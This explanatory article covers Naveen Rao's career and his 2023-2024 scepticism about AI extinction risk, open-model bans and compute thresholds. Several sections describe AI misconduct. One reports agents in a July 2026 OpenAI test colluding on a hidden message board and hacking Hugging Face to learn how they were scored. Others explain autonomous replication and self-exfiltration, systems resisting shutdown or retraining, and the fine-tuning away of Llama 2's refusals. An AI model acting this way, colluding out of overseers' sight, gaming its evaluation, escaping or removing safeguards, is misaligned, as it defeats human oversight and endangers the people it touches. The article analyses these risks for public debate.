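# Naveen Rao's scepticism about existential risk from AI

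## Who is Naveen Rao, and what debate about AI risk did he join?

Naveen Rao is an American chip designer, neuroscientist and entrepreneur who has founded three companies, all aimed at making artificial intelligence cheaper to train or run. The best known, MosaicML, sold software that let businesses train their own AI models. The data company Databricks bought it in 2023 for $1.3 billion and put Rao in charge of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

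That same year a public argument broke out over existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Rao was sceptical. He told interviewers that the warnings rested on guesswork, that laws restricting AI development would only push the work elsewhere, and that outlawing models anyone can download would make AI less safe.

### Chips, brains and cheap training

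The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Naveen Rao said in Orrick's *Talking AI*, a law firm's podcast recorded in July 2023, that this fact probably led him to everything he did afterwards. As an undergraduate in the 1990s he worked on neuromorphic circuits, which are chips that imitate the way nerve cells compute. He graduated in 1997, spent ten years at Silicon Valley start-ups, and returned to university in 2007 for a doctorate in computational neuroscience, the study of how the brain processes information. He had "a kid and a half" at the time and his family thought he was nuts, he recalled in *MosaicML's product-market fit journey* (2023), a podcast interview for the venture capital firm Unusual Ventures. On a podcast from another investor, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he said he took the degree because he wanted to bring intelligence to machines in an economically feasible way,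 since anything too expensive "won't take off".

After his doctorate, Rao joined the chip maker Qualcomm as neural networks were starting to work well. These are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Rao thought they needed their own kind of computer, with many processors working in parallel. Qualcomm turned the idea down, so he left and started Nervana Systems in 2014. Intel bought it two years later for what he says was $408 million. He says Intel promptly froze the team's hiring, while colleagues told him that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was a fad. About a year after the purchase, Intel's chief executive gave him an AI division to run. He left Intel in early 2020.

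By then, Rao told Orrick, Nvidia had largely won the contest over hardware. Two obstacles still kept ordinary companies from training large AI models. Training was expensive, and even a large firm would not budget $10 million for a project with no clear return. It was also difficult, because running one training job across a thousand graphics processors required specialists, and few firms outside OpenAI and Google employed them. MosaicML, which Rao co-founded in January 2021, tried to solve both problems.

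MosaicML's founders first hoped to replace backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each number in a network should change to reduce the network's errors. That proved impractical, but they found many smaller changes to the training process that together cut its cost by a factor of four, five or even ten on the same hardware. MosaicML released many of these in late 2021 as Composer, a free software library for researchers. In the Unusual Ventures interview, Rao said that training an image-recognition model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, took 20 minutes on one rented machine with the tools and three or four hours without them. He told Orrick that the company had cut the cost of training large language models from millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands. These figures are Rao's own claims about his company's product.

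A firm that spends an amount *F* on training a model and keeps a fraction *m* of each dollar it earns from running it recovers the training cost only when revenue reaches *F*/*m*. Rao gave the example of a $10 million model with a 30% margin, which needs a little over $30 million in sales to break even. If training costs a tenth as much, the required revenue also falls to a tenth, and a hospital or a bank can justify a model for a narrow purpose that OpenAI would never pursue.

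MosaicML began to get paying customers in mid-2022. They received the training recipe and code, and they owned the finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Rao said he was surprised by how much companies wanted to own their models. They did not want to rent something that might become central to their business, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 they also worried about sending private data to an outside supplier. The Unusual Ventures host said MosaicML's revenue grew from zero to more than $30 million in about six months.

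Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, noticed MosaicML because it beat Databricks to a customer, the coding company Replit. He and Rao met at a San Francisco conference in March 2023, according to *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*, published by Newcomer, the technology newsletter that hosted the event. In May, Ghodsi raised the idea of buying MosaicML. The sale closed in July, and Databricks paid most of the price in its own stock.

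### The models MosaicML gave away

MosaicML also published foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. It released them as open models, so anyone could download the weights, run them and modify them. MPT-7B, released in May 2023, had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). MPT-30B followed in June with 30 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. In March 2024, Rao's group released DBRX under the Databricks name, with 132 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. DBRX had a "mixture of experts" design, which divides parts of the network into specialised blocks and activates only a few for each token, so it used about 36 billion parameters for each token.

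Rao said that MosaicML gave its models away partly as marketing. "We're not maximalists in any direction other than building a company," he told Unusual Ventures. The free models brought developers to the company's paid tools. He compared a model to a car, which nobody wants after a few years. The ability to build and customise the next model lasts longer, and MosaicML charged for that. The company had tested the idea earlier in a smaller project with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They trained PubMedGPT on decades of biomedical papers, on the theory that a specialised model would do better in its own field and cost less.

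### Unconventional AI

Rao left his job running AI at Databricks in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025) reported that he was moving to an advisory role and that Databricks planned to invest in his next venture. With that company, Unconventional AI, he returned to the 20-watt question. In *Investing in Unconventional* (2025), Bornstein, Appenzeller and Raghuram, three partners at Andreessen Horowitz, explained why their firm was co-leading its $475 million first round. They wrote that AI models work with probabilities, which digital chips can only imitate with long lists of exact numbers. An analog chip could use its own physics instead, in theory with about a thousandth of the power.

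So far the company has demonstrated its approach only in software and has no chip. In June 2026 it released Un-0, a set of six image-generating models. Unconventional's *Un-0*, the models' download page, explains that linked oscillators start out of step at random, each one shifts the timing of the others, and a decoder turns the pattern they reach into a picture. The smallest model simulates 1,024 oscillators and the largest 16,384, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reported image quality comparable to that of established methods, though the pictures are at most 64 pixels on a side. It also reported that the company had fewer than 50 employees and had given no date for commercial hardware. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional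 AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* still listed only the company's first funding round, at a valuation of $4.5 billion.

### The argument over extinction in 2023

The argument that AI poses an existential risk predates ChatGPT, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of it. It starts from the possibility that developers will build systems better than people at planning, research and persuasion. Training rewards behaviour that scores well rather than writing a goal into the system directly, so a system can score well while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, and the difference may show only when circumstances change. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would stop it from achieving that goal, and it might be good enough at deception or gathering resources to succeed. People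 normally fix a technology after watching it fail, but the first serious failure of such a system might leave them no chance to fix it. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, a news report from March 2023, summed up the worry as an AI that acquires the goal of destroying humanity, but the argument requires only that a sufficiently powerful AI be indifferent to people.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the open-model company Stability AI. Mostaque's signature shows that people committed to open models did not all oppose a pause. He defended his decision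 on stage at the conference where Rao met Ghodsi, and Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit* quotes him calling more advanced models a possible "existential threat" to society.

The letter's critics otherwise agreed on little. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought it exaggerated what language models could do and called it "dripping with #AIHype". Critics who shared her view wanted attention on existing harms, such as biased recommendations and misinformation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, objected from industry's side, arguing that only governments could enforce a pause and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, warned that a pause could give China an advantage.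 Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, questioned whether a pause was practical because she was not sure there was "a single plug" to pull.

Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a much shorter text of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no particular policy proposal, which made it easier to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern neural networks. After that it was hard to argue that only outsiders were worried, although the chief executives' signatures also gave critics an obvious target.

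Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, criticised the statement the same day. The three writers, a philosopher and two computer scientists, granted that the year's advances had perhaps made a rogue system more likely, but they disputed its priority. They argued that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help would probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and sooner. They also argued that the executives who signed were well placed to gather power, and that the rules those executives proposed would entrench them further. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. If the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the three wrote, they should shut down their data centres, and if they believed the danger lay further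 off, more urgent harms should come first.

The dilemma is a little too simple, because a danger some years away can still be urgent if the defence against it also takes years to build. Many signatories believed this. The point about power is harder to dismiss, and Rao would make his own version of it.

Rao's position differs from that of each of these critics. He had spent a decade arguing that large neural networks would do remarkable things, so he was unlikely to dismiss them as hype, and he accepted that machines would eventually reach human intelligence and act on their own decisions. He disputed when this would happen and what governments should do in the meantime. In early November 2023 he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit, where ministers and laboratory heads discussed the most advanced models.

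### Where Rao's views are on record

Five interviews touch on risk or regulation. Two come with a transcript that names each speaker, and they carry most of the weight.

- **July 2023.** Orrick's podcast, with a full transcript. Most of it concerns founding and selling companies. Rao calls talk of AI fully replacing people "a bit science fiction" and discusses privacy and copyright law.
- **November 15, 2023.** A 22-minute conversation on stage with Ghodsi at the second Cerebral Valley summit. Newcomer published a summary that reports Rao's views on existential risk, followed by a transcript that opens with time stamps and no speaker names.
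- **November 27, 2023.** The Unusual Ventures interview, with a full transcript. This is his longest statement on both existential risk and regulation. He mentions the British summit as "a couple of weeks ago", so the recording dates from about the middle of the month.
- **Undated, after the Databricks purchase.** A Sunday Times technology podcast, The Times' *MosaicML's Naveen Rao*, with show notes only.
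- **Undated, probably May 2024 or soon after.** The Aarthi and Sriram Show's *The State of AI*, with show notes only. The episode covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's developer conference, both from that May, and has a segment of about three and a half minutes headed "Is open-sourcing AI dangerous?"

Ghodsi also took part in the stage conversation. He had his own reasons for favouring open models, and his views are easy to confuse with Rao's. It was Ghodsi who asked, at the March summit, whether anyone wanted a world in which five companies had the models. The Sunday Times show notes list a segment of about ninety seconds on "the fallacy of AI doomerism". A "doomer" is an often dismissive label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. The phrase is the programme's heading, and the notes do not attribute the words to Rao.

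## Why did Rao think existential risk was overstated?

On November 15, 2023, at the second Cerebral Valley summit, the host Eric Newcomer asked Rao and Ghodsi whether they worried about existential risk or thought the talk was a way to hype the industry. Newcomer mentioned that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw something like a 20% chance of a really bad outcome. Rao thought that figure was "way, way overcalling it". He accepted that AI would eventually match or exceed human intelligence, and disagreed only about how soon.

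The three-minute exchange contains four reasons for thinking the danger is exaggerated: human-level AI is a long way off, training costs too much for AI systems to reproduce, computer viruses already do what people fear AI will do, and other dangers are already here. Rao has received credit for all four, but Ghodsi probably made the argument about cost.

### Who was speaking?

The transcript doesn't name the speakers, so they have to be identified from what they say. The man who answers first makes fun of companies that say they are building a model that will take over the world and then ask for regulation. He tells his colleague that they are "not exactly on the same page", because the colleague thinks the risk is "way less" than 20%, while he would put it a little higher than his colleague does. He then offers to "argue sort of his side" and explains how the cost of training protects us.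 He ends by calling the 20% figure "completely random" and asking what the other man thinks. The other man begins his reply with "way, way overcalling it" and then discusses the time scale, viruses and robots.

The man who replies is almost certainly Rao, who made the same points about viruses and the time scale in his Unusual Ventures interview that month. Ghodsi must therefore have made the argument from cost on Rao's behalf, though Newcomer credits it to Rao in the written summary. This possible mistake matters little, because Rao took up the argument when his turn came. Using Ghodsi's figure, he said restrictions would become relevant at some point, especially once a model like GPT-4 cost one cent to make.

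A remark about regulating AI in weapons immediately follows Rao's list of present dangers, but it reads like someone else interrupting, so it is safer not to count it among his views.

### What the 20% meant

The number probably came from the host's newsletter. Four weeks earlier, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* had quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That includes catastrophes from which civilisation could recover, as well as extinction. Rao gave no number, and he and Amodei may have differed partly because they were judging different risks.

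His confidence is also hard to reconcile with what he had said a few minutes earlier. He told the audience that AI models could do "potentially very damaging things", but that he did not know what form the damage would take, and that people who professed to know were "kind of full of shit". If nobody knows, it is unclear how Rao could know that 20% was far too high. Ghodsi's complaint that the figure was random is stronger. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so any percentage is a judgement, including a low one such as 1%.

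More recent estimates have not moved towards Rao's. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50% (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Two months later Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an estimate that Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised as a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence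 powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

These numbers cannot be averaged, because Christiano's concerns what an AI would be able to do, while Hubinger's concerns what will happen to people. Most also come from people who chose to work on AI risk and were likely to rate it highly to begin with. They still make the host's suggestion of hype less convincing, since Hubinger spoke up after a resignation, which is not a usual way to promote a company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the charge in its headline.

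### How far off is human-level AI?

Rao had explained in July 2023 why he thought the time scale was long. He told Orrick that for the next three to five years AI would mostly act as a "co-pilot" for people in fields such as law, finance and medicine. He said "full replacement of humans" was "a bit science fiction" because nobody had built models that truly reasoned as people do or matched them at causal inference (working out what causes what). He was talking about replacing people at work, not about extinction.

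His view of the technology had changed little by December 2024. In Amplify Partners' *Building Deep Tech Beyond the SaaS Playbook* (2024), he described language models as estimators of conditional probabilities, meaning that they estimate how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Rao said that these networks could not do counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if something were different) and did not simulate outcomes before making decisions. He called AGI (artificial general intelligence) "a stupid term".

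The formula correctly describes what a model produces, but not what the model must compute to produce it, so it doesn't establish as much as Rao needed. A model that reliably predicts the next line of a correct proof needs some way to tell which lines follow from the earlier ones.

Rao wanted his next systems to break a problem into sub-goals and make true decisions, "essentially giving a machine intention". The case for existential risk rests on systems that plan towards goals of their own. If Rao was right that language models lacked this ability, they were safer than they looked, but the danger would grow as engineers like him succeeded in adding it.

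Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, gave a very different timeline. In 2025 they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Rao had also looked 20 years ahead on stage and said he did not know what would happen, which is compatible with Hinton's 10% estimate.

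Events have since weakened Rao's premise. In November 2023 he could fairly tell Unusual Ventures that nobody had a truly autonomous AI that "roves around the world" and acts on things. Anthropic later estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimates rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share deserves some caution, but the increase is hard to reconcile with describing AI as a co-pilot.

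Some people still hold a position close to Rao's. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that in any case it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He dismisses the labs' reply, that AI will find those innovations itself, as an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. Newport may be right about the number of innovations, but that number is no longer a good guide to how many years they will take, because AI now does a good part of the searching.

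Rao has said little about risk since 2024 that can be quoted. He joined a panel for IBM's *Scaling AI, agent-led future and race to AGI* (2024), which had a segment headed "AGI hype", and discussed causality and AGI in *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025). The published notes to both concern what AI can do rather than whether it is dangerous. No post by him on X about existential risk, or exchange there with a named critic, has a confirmed date and wording.

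### Would the cost of training protect us?

Ghodsi's argument, which is more structured than the others, starts from the large amount of money and time it took to train GPT-4. The scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, imply that a better model takes still more of both. If a model like GPT-4 instead cost one cent and took one second to make, someone could write a program, called a genetic algorithm, that trains many variants, keeps the best, changes them slightly and repeats. AI would then be reproducing and improving by itself. Since training is nowhere near that cheap or fast, Ghodsi concluded, "we're safe".

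How long that protection would last depends on how fast the cost falls. Nobody on stage gave a dollar figure for GPT-4, so this illustration assumes $100 million. To reach one cent, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 10 billion, or 10¹⁰. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that would take 10 / log₁₀ *r* years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to one cent |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 44 |
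| Threefold | 21 |
| Tenfold | 10 |

The slowest rate in the table is based on work by a researcher interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, who had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved every 16 months. That figure measures only improvements in algorithms. If the price of computing also halved every two years, the cost would fall about 2.4-fold a year and the wait would be about 27 years. An old result for image recognition is a poor guide to what language models cost now, so the table is most useful for showing how much the wait depends on the rate.

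Self-improvement doesn't require training runs anywhere near as cheap as one cent, so Ghodsi's protection may not last the decade or more implied by these numbers. A budget of $100 million would buy 10 billion runs at one cent each, but a search needs that many only if it changes models more or less blindly. At $100,000 a run, the same budget buys a thousand, which might be plenty for a system that has good ideas about what to change. Costs would fall to that level in a little over six years at the threefold rate and in three at the tenfold rate.

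MosaicML's researchers worked out many of their savings on small networks, where experiments were cheap, without needing a genetic algorithm or a one-cent model. An AI system doing the same kind of research could improve its successors without retraining a giant model at every step. Judging by Anthropic's figures, this seems to have begun, with people still supervising. It is also a little strange that Rao relied on expensive training as a safeguard when his company existed to make training cheap. The largest saving he claimed for MosaicML was tenfold, which at the threefold rate takes about two years off the wait.

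A more basic objection is that a model does not need to be trained again to reproduce, because its weights are a file that can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, MosaicML's MPT-7B is 14 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The much larger DBRX would take about 35 minutes. The copy also needs suitable computers to run on, which for DBRX means several data-centre processors. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. The real obstacles to this are security and access to computing power, not the $100 million spent on training.

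High costs keep amateurs from building the most powerful models, but they offer much less protection from the companies that can pay. Those companies' models are the ones Amodei and Christiano worry about. A model might also be dangerous without leaving the data centre where it was trained. Christiano argued, in Patel's summary, that even a system trained entirely inside one could have abilities that left humans "very little chance of competing with it or controlling it".

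### Are escaping AIs just another computer virus?

Rao was unimpressed by talk of AI models escaping. He said on stage that computer viruses replicate and escape too, and asked whether this was a new problem or an old one that people had relabelled as AI to frighten everyone. He told Unusual Ventures that existing software already had many of the problems people blamed on AI, and that "we have technological solutions for that".

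This argument is in tension with the one about cost. Ghodsi said AI was safe because it could not reproduce, whereas Rao pointed out that software has been reproducing for decades and the world has coped. The two are consistent only if Ghodsi meant producing better models and Rao meant plain copying. On that reading, Rao's argument is quite strong. Copying alone has never come close to ending civilisation, so anyone who fears an escaped AI has to explain what it would do after escaping that a computer virus would not.

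The usual answer is that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer in pursuit of a task) would adapt. It can try something else when its first attempt fails, and it can do things nobody told it to do. A computer virus follows instructions its author wrote, and once defenders have a sample they can work out how it spreads and block it.

That stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when agents taking an OpenAI test of their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed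 to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

This is hard to describe as a virus with AI slapped on, because the person who writes a virus decides what it is for. Here the agents chose a target outside the test, and hundreds of them worked on it together, apparently because training had made them pursue high scores. That resembles what people worry about when they imagine systems that score well while pursuing something their developers did not intend.

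The incident supports Rao in one respect. People noticed, investigated and survived the failure, and he had always expected to learn from problems as they appeared. It also falls short of autonomous replication, because breaking into a company's computers is different from setting up on them and staying there. Nobody has tested whether defenders could remove a capable AI that had established itself in this way. Amodei evidently doubts that there is much time to prepare. Franzen reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

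### Should present harms come first?

Rao wanted people to focus on "real threats that we have today". He named disinformation and robot safety, and mentioned a factory worker whom a robot had killed about two weeks earlier.

Richards and Lajoie, who research neuroscience and AI, and Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, had made the case more fully that year in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They argued that talk of a rogue superintelligence might itself do harm, because it could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, manipulation, disinformation and military misuse. They also argued, as Rao did not, that work on present problems could reduce the long-term danger. Robot safety is an example, since what engineers learn by making a machine reliably do what they intended may matter for more powerful machines.

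Other present harms have less in common with loss of control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". A government could eliminate AI-made disinformation and still not know how to control a system smarter than its own experts.

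Even where the argument works, it is about how to divide attention and doesn't show whether 20% is too high. Someone can think the chance of catastrophe is 20% and still want more money for robot safety. Franzen comes close to holding both concerns, though he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone. Many people who fear extinction also fear such uses of AI.

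The claim about distraction can at least be tested against evidence, and governments have since provided a partial test. According to Brookings, policymakers at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris moved away from the focus on existential risk that had marked the international meetings of 2023 and 2024. If talk of extinction had been crowding out work on disinformation and unsafe robots, that work should have gained from the change, but nobody has shown that it did.

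## Why did Rao oppose limits on AI development and open models?

In the Unusual Ventures interview of November 2023, Rao said he would advise a regulator to leave development alone and look for technical fixes as problems appeared. He had just attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, though what he argued there is not on record. He felt most strongly about open models, and said that if you ban them, "you create the problem you were trying to solve".

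### Waiting for better data

Rao thought there was "a lot of guesswork happening" about AI's dangers, and he preferred to wait for evidence before writing rules. This is a reasonable default. A rule aimed at the wrong danger imposes a burden without protecting anyone, and it may stay in force long after people have seen the mistake. But waiting works only if people survive the first serious failure and governments can act between the warning and the disaster, and those who fear extinction doubt both.

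If Rao was right that nobody could predict what these systems would do, that was also a reason to be careful with steps that cannot be reversed, such as letting anyone publish a powerful model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government can repeal a bad rule.

Rao's claim that rules push development elsewhere is strongest when a single country limits training. "If you want to help another person, slow down your own development," he said, adding that the EU had done this to itself a few times. The claim is weaker for rules about what companies may sell. The EU's AI Act covers firms that sell into Europe wherever they are based, so moving a laboratory to Texas gains them little. A company may instead withhold the product without moving its laboratory, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its Llama models that handle images out of the EU.

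International agreement would reduce the problem, and the Bletchley summit was an attempt at it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm but did not bind them to do anything. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. An American ban on open models would not have stopped DeepSeek, so Rao's objection had some merit.

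### Would closing open models make AI less safe?

Rao defended companies' right to publish their models but never said they had a duty to. On safety, he argued that a ban would shut out academic researchers while companies with a profit motive kept building.

Rao wanted "every smart person in the world" looking at AI systems. To study why a model behaves as it does, researchers usually need its weights. With them, a university group can trace what happens inside the network, retrain it with one thing changed, and let another group repeat the experiment. Through a company's chat service, researchers can mostly only send questions and read answers, and the company may change the model during the study.

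When Databricks released DBRX in March 2024, Rao also argued against concentrating control of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held that the most powerful models should stay closed for safety. Rao called this "hogwash" in Capital Brief's *OpenAI rival Databricks says Sam Altman's open-source stance is 'hogwash'*. "If you're really serious about safety, you need to decentralise it," he said. He did not believe that giving control to one group, supposedly more altruistic than everyone else, could make AI safe.

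OpenAI had once published its models too, but in March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said this had been a mistake. He argued that if AI is going to be extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). He expected that it would eventually be easy to do a great deal of harm with such models.

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish demonstrated this in October 2023 on Llama 2, Meta's open model. They retrained the 70-billion-parameter chat version on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, using a single graphics processor and spending less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. A company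 that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve the safeguards, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machine.

Lermen's team could run the experiment only because Meta had released the weights, and outsiders found the weakness, as Rao would have predicted. But finding it didn't fix the copies already in circulation. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want the corrected version, whereas a person who wants a model for its harmful answers has no reason to install a safer one. The case for many minds is therefore good for understanding models but much weaker for fixing them.

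Developers can also give outsiders access to a model without publishing its weights. Elizabeth Seger, whom Filan (2023) interviewed on his podcast the same week that Rao's interview appeared, had just led a large report on open release for the Centre for Governance of AI, a research organisation. It concluded that some highly capable models expected soon might be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers deeper access. Seger nonetheless said in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that releasing a model openly would be a net benefit in the vast majority of cases, though there might be exceptions.

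Vetted access largely answers Rao's argument about research but not his argument about power, because the company still decides who may examine the model. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the model is. The case for a gatekeeper is very weak for a system like MPT-7B and strong for one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Governments have mostly accepted this without deciding where the limit should be. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring for more. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio that grew out of the Bletchley summit, credits open models with real benefits for research, especially for people with few resources. It also accepts the critics' main points: developers cannot recall the models,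 users can remove the safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to trace. The way open release creates danger is therefore well established, but it remains unclear how much extra harm it has caused.

According to the episode summary of TBPN's *Open Source vs. Closed Source, NVIDIA Backs SSI* (2026), the dispute had turned by July 2026 to whether open models would spread the ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had not released the weights of the models involved in that month's attack on Hugging Face, so keeping a model closed did not guarantee safety. But an open model with the same skills would make them available to anyone who could afford to run it.

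### A line at 10²⁶ operations

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. The total number of operations used to train a model is called training compute, and a level above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold.

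Two weeks later the subject came up on stage at Cerebral Valley. Newcomer's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the one who assesses the order in detail appears to be Rao. He liked the order's attention to transparency and the role it gave to NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, which he called "a good natural home" for the work. He opposed the threshold because a model that looked enormous one year would look ordinary the next, and he said the figure would probably look silly in five years. He also asked what numerical precision the operations should have, and whether a government committee would need a year to change the figure.

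Rao spoke of "limits", but the order did not forbid anyone from training models above the threshold, and he conceded that it was "kind of soft". His questions also had answers. The order's counting rule was crude but clear. It treated integer and floating-point operations alike, so a rough 8-bit calculation counted as much as a precise 32-bit one. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, which did not need a vote in Congress.

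The threshold was far above anything Rao's group built. A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For DBRX, *N* is the 36 billion parameters active for any one token.

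| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | about 2,400 times |
| MPT-30B | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | about 560 times |
| DBRX | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | about 39 times |

Counting all 132 billion of DBRX's parameters would raise its training compute to 9.5 × 10²⁴, still about a tenth of the threshold. Even GPT-4 was probably under the threshold, since the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵. Rao was right that the threshold was "pretty high" for that year or the next. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 passed it in February 2025.

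He was also right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but this can make it too loose as well as too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable. As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²³ in five years, less than a sixth of what DBRX used. Such savings are a good reason to lower the threshold over time or to test what models can do, but not a good reason to have no rule.

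President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Four days later, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja (2025) discussed the decision as part of a turn towards "relentless innovation". The part Rao had praised lasted longer, as the AI testing institute that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

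### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covered models that took more than this to train and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

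No open model at the time met that definition. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Publishers of open models worried about the next generation, because the original developer would have remained responsible for modified copies unless someone else spent more than $10 million and used a great deal of compute to make the changes. That responsibility is a real burden for a company that cannot see what people do with its model.

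Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection is similar to Rao's complaint about thresholds, although Newsom's reasoning suggests that the law should cover more models.

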